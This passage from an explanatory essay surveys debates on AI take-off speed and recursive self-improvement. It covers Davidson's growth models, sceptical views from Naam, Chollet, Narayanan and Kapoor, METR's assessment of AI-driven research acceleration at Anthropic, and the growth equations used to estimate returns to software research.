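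In the simulation, the middle 80% of results run from 0.8 to 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model leaves out both sudden jumps and delays in putting AI to use. He also cautioned that his probabilities were "massively in flux".

World output passes through intermediate growth rates in this model. Ten years before AI can do every cognitive task, the median doubling time is 21 years. It falls to 8.4 years with five years to go, 2.4 years with two to go, and about eight months in the final year. Interpolating between these figures suggests that output would grow by only about 85% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. That is just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires for a slow take-off, so this one would count as fast even though the model has no sudden jump.

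Davidson assumed that AI improves continuously with more research and computing power, so his results aren't evidence against Yudkowsky's thresholds, but they do show that a take-off can be short without any threshold. The model also ignores training data and treats every better algorithm as if it only saved computing power.

Davidson's later work concentrated on what happens after AI can do all the research. His 2023 report had covered this only briefly, with a guess that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. In 2025, he and Houlden simulated that stage in detail. They used a software doubling time of three months, down from roughly a year in the 2023 report, partly because they also counted training data and scaffolds as software.

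### Gradual progress that feels sudden

Even rapid growth in AI would show up late in total output figures. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Christiano imagined an automated sector that doubles every year or two. When it makes up 10% of the economy, it adds about five percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. If the sector doubles every eighteen months, then about five years earlier it would have been only 1% of the economy and added roughly half a point, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year.

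People may also fail to react to a change they can see coming. Yudkowsky's example was Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves while regulators moved at their usual slow pace and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that progress may look smooth afterwards, once people know which measure to plot, but that at the time they have to guess which of many measures matters.

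The expected speed of take-off affects what seems worth doing now. If one project will control the whole transition, its technical decisions matter most, and it has to get them right in advance. A take-off over several years would involve many companies and governments, so the same essay recommends building the capacity to influence their policies. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, expects a slow take-off to give more visible warning, because the feedback would become strong only after AI had automated physical work along its whole supply chain. Physical technology would therefore begin to improve noticeably before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking. Even so, she expects the world to become unrecognisable within a few years of that point. On Davidson's median forecast, if a government started work on a law when AI could do a fifth of cognitive tasks and took three years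 to pass it, AI could do all of them by the time the law took effect.

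## The case that progress will stay close to a human pace

Some writers accept that AI already helps build better AI but still expect no take-off. The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks each improvement contributes too little to the next. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks intelligence depends so much on its surroundings that a cleverer machine would soon be limited by something other than its intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, with people doing the parts of the work that nobody can fully specify.

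### A loop that is five to ten times too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam concludes that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. Noah Smith, the economics writer who hosted the essay, is agnostic about the argument and doubts that it matters much in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" either way.

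In the growth model, the loop sustains itself only if the returns to software research (r) are at least 1. Naam puts r at about 0.1 to 0.2, if his measure is equivalent, while Eth and Davidson put it at 0.5 to 2. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips and software efficiency first doubled in a month, the next doubling would take at least sixteen months with Naam's figure and between three weeks and two months with Eth and Davidson's.

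*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) takes much of its evidence from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, or about 7% for each doubling of tokens. Naam adds that Anthropic has described more powerful AI as key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If so, much of AI's help may only be making up for the growing difficulty of the research.

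The token figures are weaker evidence than they look. Experiments need chips, so writing 124 times as much text could never have produced 124 times as many experiments. A count of experiments also doesn't measure how informative each one is, and Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to gain a lot by choosing experiments better. Naam answers that even fully autonomous AI would face diminishing returns at every step. He calls his estimate of the loop's strength tentative and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

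In his October essay, he asks whether adding more agents could make up for a weak loop. In the experiments he reviews, more agents helped to solve many problems faster but did much less to make harder problems solvable, and the benefit sometimes levelled off. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains. If the measured and assumed gains are both extrapolated to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues that the more agents and computing power a company applies to a problem, the more of their work is duplicated or wasted.

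OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a difficult case for this view. Many people credit the result to a large swarm of agents working in parallel. It shows that such a system can solve an extremely hard problem, but not how much the swarm's size contributed. Measuring that would require giving the same model the same problem with far fewer agents.

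### Twelve minutes of real work

Naam's third essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares benchmark results with the work AI does inside companies. An extrapolation from other benchmark scores put the best model's METR time horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, meaning it could complete 80% of tasks that take a person that long. According to Naam, this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon in Google's, which implies horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

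The gap is partly because the best model on the benchmarks was not the one in the companies' data. When Naam compares the same models, the benchmark estimates are still 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He blames the kind of task benchmarks use. A computer must be able to mark each answer right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messier ones researchers face. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or the extrapolated benchmarks would have predicted.

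Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. A short horizon is also compatible with a large speed-up. If a researcher gives an AI five twelve-minute tasks, spends a minute checking each, and redoes the one that fails, an hour's work takes the researcher 17 minutes. But the researcher is still needed, so Naam's figures are better evidence against AI that runs research by itself than against AI that makes researchers faster.

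Naam's view can be tested clearly against the forecasts he criticises, in which AI completes tasks in 2027 that would take a person years. He expects the tasks AI can complete in real research to remain far shorter, and companies to need ever more resources to keep up the present pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) weakens his claim in September that there was no sign of acceleration. It found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. The loop could still be weak, because progress can speed up sharply when AI first takes over a large share of the research, even if r is well below 1, and then slow again as the remaining problems get harder. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but one doubling isn't enough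 to show whether it will.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, begins with what he called a purely empirical statement, quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that none of the billions of human brains that have ever existed has designed an intelligence greater than its own. He explained this by treating the brain as one part of a larger system that also includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. In his own summary, reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation, and that the environment currently limits it. A Roman engineer had much the same brain as a modern engineer but could not have designed a jet engine.

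On this view, civilisation as a whole designs AI, and it has been improving its own tools for centuries without an explosive speed-up. Chollet argued that science had absorbed exponentially more people and computing power while its progress stayed roughly linear, because as a field grows, new bottlenecks appear and its members find it harder to work together. He also thought that computers had become only incrementally more useful since 1992, despite enormous gains in performance.

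If he is right, adding millions of AI researchers over the next two years would keep progress on roughly its current trend, because something other than intelligence would soon limit their work. Davidson and Houlden, by contrast, estimate about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would produce at least three years of progress in one year.

The fact about single brains is the weakest part of the argument, because AI would work as millions of copies rather than as one person with one lifetime. Language models have also learned from much of the written record, where Chollet thinks human intelligence mostly resides, so each new model starts with a large part of its surroundings built in.

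Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, partly because no problem-solving method beats all others across every possible problem. The forum post *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* answers that this matters only if all possible data are equally likely. A superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people in our universe, which is not completely random.

Chollet's claim about linear progress depends on what one measures. Computer speed has grown exponentially, but if people value each doubling about as much as the last, the benefit will seem to rise linearly. His point about bottlenecks and the difficulty of working together doesn't depend on the choice of measure, and it resembles Hanson's case for gradual improvement across a whole community.

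AI's results in mathematics in 2026 count against the idea that surroundings are always the limit. Mathematicians had access to much the same literature as the systems that solved these problems. Better or more plentiful thinking was enough, in a subject where a researcher needs little more than a library and a computer. The results are much weaker evidence about fields that depend on laboratories, patients or factories, where Chollet's argument is stronger.

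### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the delay comes after the research. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides progress into stages, each with its own speed limits. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these into products, which people and businesses must then decide to adopt. Since AI changes the economy only once it is widely used, they expect its transformative effects to take decades. They reject fast take-off and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

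Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who build simple apps with the editor are the early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, people change how they do things to suit the technology, and software might become extremely personalised. Testing the language model does not show whether the product is useful.

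The "AI as normal technology" thesis counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also warned readers who had adopted the view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis doesn't depend on models being weak, so the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it by themselves.

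One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first. It argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies, and that Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument for the later stages. Even if their essay is right about the economy, AI research could still accelerate dramatically, because an AI company can start using a new research tool as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators.

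In September 2026, Narayanan discussed research inside AI companies in a comment on an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's work AI does. He distinguished several steps that people tend to conflate. Handing a task to AI is different from automating it, and automating every task would still not automate the whole process. An automated process need not produce faster progress, and faster progress need not become recursive self-improvement or an explosion.

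Narayanan's evidence comes from programming. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, but it's unclear how much their users have benefited. Narayanan thinks people will keep the work that lies between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He also worries that researchers who consult similar models will come up with similar ideas, which would slow the field down even as each person produces more.

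On Anthropic's chart, the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at zero. Narayanan predicts no sudden change even if AI comes to do every task in most cognitive jobs, because people would still limit the overall pace. In the faster forecasts, progress accelerates most at exactly that point, when the last human bottleneck disappears.

METR's finding, weeks later, weakened one step in his argument. If AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, then automation can speed up progress well before it is complete. His claim about the remaining human work still stands, because no company has yet removed people from the process. But companies may be keeping people involved partly by choice. Narayanan wants people to stay in the loop so that they remain in control, and suggests regulating fully closed loops. He welcomed OpenAI's statement that it should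 not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until this is safe. Yet OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Smith quotes in introducing Naam's September essay, said the company's top priority was AI that can do AI research, ahead of models that sell. A company could drop a limit it set for itself much faster than it could overcome a technical one.

### Disputes over the METR report

Some sceptics question the evidence of acceleration itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and withheld the most useful evidence, shortly before seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in a stock market launch. The timing is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. METR disclosed the redactions and wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam does not dispute the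 finding, but he calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the evidence when it expects to reach a doubled pace soon.

Another apparent acceleration, this time at OpenAI, may have an ordinary explanation. Later in November, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text, which showed a sharp improvement from about March 2026. In a forum comment, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the basic training that teaches models to predict text. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that appeared around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The jump could then have come from human researchers' accumulated ideas and unused computing power, without any contribution from AI. The commenter does not claim that this is definitely what happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.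 If this explanation is right, the pace should fall back once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the Anthropic report. He stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This counts against Naam's view that there are strong diminishing returns at every step, though they might appear only after AI has done more of the research. Mowshowitz still thinks some people have overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that fail if progress turns out to be slower.

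Davidson, who has done much of the modelling behind the faster forecasts, accepts that algorithms that need large training runs make a software intelligence explosion less likely. But he guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for growth in chips to distort the results much. He has asked them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

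## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

By late 2026 several groups had tried to measure how much AI speeds up technical work, and their results ranged from a 20% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. Part of the spread is due to models improving after the slowdown was measured in early 2025. The rest is mostly because the groups measured different things: how fast a programmer finishes a task, how much an employee produces, or how fast a company's models improve.

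### The 2025 trial and what followed

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but on average it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools.

The trial provides little information about the models of late 2026, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up. Later surveys depend on the same kind of judgement.

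METR then began a follow-up with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that 30% to 50% of the developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. The trial was probably also missing the most active AI users. METR concluded that newer models probably did speed developers up and that its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. It also expected the method to become less reliable as models improved, because it requires developers who will sometimes work without AI.

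### Why self-reports and lines of code mislead

Surveys avoid that difficulty, but respondents can again misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Looking back, participants thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial that found a slowdown. The trial involved different people, so the two results could both be right, but the contrast is a reason to give the survey answers less weight.

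Speed and value differ partly because AI changes which tasks people do. Kwa's colleagues use AI to make things they would never have made by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. AI may do such a job more than 20 times as fast as a person, but the job may be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary work. An average speed-up that includes these jobs will overstate the gain in useful research.

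In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much output with AI as without it. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

The meaning of "four times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Greenblatt, gives it a strict definition. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI assistance but every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing this much benefit, a labour uplift of 4.

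Code output can be counted without relying on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged (added to the company's shared software) eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa worked out what the eightfold increase could mean for research. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps them with nothing else. The standard economic formula then raises the increase in code to the power of that share:

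labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

This assumes that more code can partly make up for less of everything else, but the answer hardly changes under other assumptions. If code were of little use without more thinking and experiments, researchers would move their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make coding about 23 times as fast, which would free so much time for other work that the uplift would still be 2.75. If code were instead a good substitute for other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding. AI would then need to make coding only about five times as fast for the same output, and the uplift would be 2.9.

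The quality of the code matters more, because AI may write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI and wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with it. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the true increase in output is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is around 2. But longer code can't easily explain the whole trend. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times within two quarters.

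Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding tools alone, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions. Any help from AI with work other than coding would raise the estimate. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive in that work, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

Companies also test models directly on research tasks. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another test measures how much faster each new model can make the same training code run. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Companies do not get a 52-fold speedup in their real training, because their engineers have usually optimised that code already. In August,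 Anthropic said that its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains (Benzinga, 2026). METR had similar trouble with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In an assessment of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving with how fast they had improved before, then tried to work out why the pace had changed.

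METR's work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed around fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

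The main measurement uses an index of model ability. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. There were 37 of them in the version discussed in May 2026 by Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The index uses a statistical model that estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time:

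expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Two systems that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if other systems' scores link their tests.

Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which includes models it has never released. METR placed these models on the timeline by the date when most employees could use them. That date matters because a model can help with research inside the company long before it is released, or even if it never is.

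Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

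Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The benchmark results alone would justify less confidence, because a rate of 1.1 is close to no acceleration. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

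Later unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which makes a lasting change in the rate of progress more plausible. Mowshowitz explains that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. An earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's model reports was about 1.7, and adding the unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

A near-doubling of the pace doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI was contributing little to AI research then, so the cause was probably a new training method that people had found. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it already includes this faster period, and the recent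 acceleration comes on top of it. However, Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions and say where redactions affected them, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details might help its competitors make faster progress. METR lists the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It saw metrics from several stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

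An outside reader can therefore see how the benchmark estimate changes under different assumptions, but can't check most of METR's reasons for settling on a doubling. Most of the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that was hard to determine.

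METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

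The difference matters because a doubling caused by AI is the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be roughly 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed on the figure.

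METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration that began in late 2025, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But it thinks that causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that with AI they now try far more of them. METR mostly describes AI helping people in this way, with early signs of AI working more independently in some parts of training.

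Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that some recent progress came from improvements becoming easier to find, not from more research effort by people or AI. The easier improvements came especially through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

Tadepalli objects more specifically that METR's estimate, which attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, leaves out extra computing power for experiments. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing, since untested ideas are worth little. Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra computing power reduces AI's share to below 50%. Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power for experiments, roughly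 explains the reduction. When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

The objection does not affect the doubling itself. It also depends partly on how one assigns credit, because the company might not have bought the extra chips if AI had not made them more useful. But the objection matters for policy, because if faster progress requires both better AI and more computing power for experiments, a government could slow progress by limiting that computing power.

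### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, makes several assumptions to get from a doubled pace to a labour uplift of four to nine times, and then to about 10:

1. AI, working through better algorithms, caused the whole doubling.
2. Growth in training compute continued at its old rate and supplied part of past progress. If algorithms and chips used to contribute one unit of progress each per year, doubling the total from two to four means that algorithms must contribute three. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the total, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
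3. Researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, and the second has not grown faster than before. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so the labour uplift has to be the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
4. Ideas get harder to find. When algorithms improve faster, researchers also use up the easy discoveries faster, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at about 10.

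An uplift of 10 is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside the company. This would achieve much more than having ten times as many employees.

The result is very sensitive to the first number. The table repeats the second and third steps for METR's central estimate and for the two figures that would not have surprised it, supposing that algorithms supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress:

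| Overall pace compared with before | How much faster algorithms must improve | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 |

So the public evidence is compatible with an uplift from about 2 to more than 20, even before the adjustment for harder ideas. The third step is uncertain too. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5 to 7 instead of 6 to 9. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments has grown along with labour, the required uplift is much lower still. Tripling both would make algorithms improve three times as fast.

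Cotra supports the higher figure with informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff said in October that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Their result is close to the higher figure of 10, but this is weak support because the polls rely on the kind of judgement that failed in the 2025 trial.

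Another cross-check uses Kwa's estimate of an uplift of 2.8 in the spring of 2026. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make algorithms improve about 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress would then be about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as before, which is close to METR's estimate with all developers' models included. Kwa's uplift covers only coding, and Anthropic has used stronger models since, so the true figure for October is probably higher, but the code data don't require anything near 10.

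### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI had transformed research at one leading company, it would probably have had some effect at the others, which have models of similar ability. It is hard to tell whether it has, because the companies publish such different figures.

Anthropic tracks how much of its research work Claude leads. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates these data and expects Claude to be leading the company's internal research by the middle of 2027. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't show how much faster research is going. If Claude led a quarter of the work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only a third faster. People might also still decide what to try next, even if Claude led many of the other tasks.

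OpenAI's data, which Naam used in his case against an explosion, show 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher, a much smaller rise than Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Experiments are closer than code to what a company needs from its researchers, but the supply of chips limits how many can be run, so the true gain in research could be well above 1.6 times.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and its own greater investment.

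A few weeks later, by contrast, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the interview, published on 29 November, he was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

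The two accounts can both be true. AI might be doing a lot of useful work that only offsets the growing difficulty of research, in which case the index would keep rising at its old rate. Alternatively, the newest models might have broken the trend after the company wrote its October report. The October account deserves more weight for now because it is based on a measured trend. The interview relies on a general judgement and a faster release schedule, and a company can release models more often without improving them any faster over the year.

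## Whether AI progress can feed on itself

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at one company, that pace could hold steady, slow or keep rising. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each improvement takes more research to find than the last. A standard equation from growth economics gives the condition under which progress keeps accelerating.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

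The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. As before, λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Dividing both sides by A shows the effect of β:

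growth rate of A = δL^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as technology advances. If β is 0.4, each doubling of the technology level A cuts the growth rate by about 24%. Growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

In most industries, new researchers come from the human population. When AI does the research, they come from the technology itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power that runs AI researchers. Doubling A then doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, so L = CA, and the equation becomes:

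dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement then speeds up research more than it slows it down by making the next idea harder to find. The returns to software research, r, are defined as λ/β, so growth accelerates if r is greater than 1.

The growth exponent p, which is 1 + λ − β, also passes 1 at this point, but it is a different number. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If both are half as large, r is still 1.5 but p is only 1.1, so progress accelerates much less sharply. (Papers differ in their notation, and Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that is p here.)

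### How many doublings it takes to reach an hour

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year. Each later doubling then takes about 13% less time than the one before. After about 66 doublings, the doubling time is down to an hour and efficiency has risen by a factor of about 10^20. If β is 0.2 instead, each doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before, and the doubling time reaches an hour after about 33 doublings, when efficiency has risen by a factor of about 10^10.

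| Time that one doubling takes | Improvement needed if β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | Improvement needed if β = 0.2 (r = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18 doublings, 5 factors of ten | 9 doublings, 3 factors of ten |
| 1 week | 29 doublings, 9 factors of ten | 14 doublings, 4 factors of ten |
| 1 day | 43 doublings, 13 factors of ten | 21 doublings, 6 factors of ten |
| 1 hour | 66 doublings, 20 factors of ten | 33 doublings, 10 factors of ten |

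All these doublings would fit into less than eight years in the first case and little more than four in the second. The harder requirement is that so much improvement must be possible. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software would have 6 to 16 factors of ten of improvement left when AI took over the research. On that guess, software with an r of 1.5 would reach its limits before its doubling time fell to an hour. If the first doubling took only a month, the software would need 14 factors of ten to reach that speed, which is within their range but near the top.

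The calculation also assumes that growth follows a power of A however large A gets. Ord shows that other equations give faster-than-exponential growth without ever reaching infinity. If the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, for example, the doublings might take 12 months, then 7, 5 and 4. That looks more explosive than the first case in the table, but the doubling times then shrink more and more slowly, and it would take over 12,000 doublings to reach one that lasts an hour. It would be hard to tell the two patterns apart from a few years of data.

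### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but the equation lets us estimate their ratio, r. When growth is steady, the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report gives a rough example for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though Eth and Davidson put little trust in this estimate.

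Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made more careful estimates for areas of AI research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares them with others. The table adds figures for three more areas from research by Epoch AI that Eth and Davidson cite:

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
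| *Efficiency vs Capability*, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Learning from trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | not given |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | not given |

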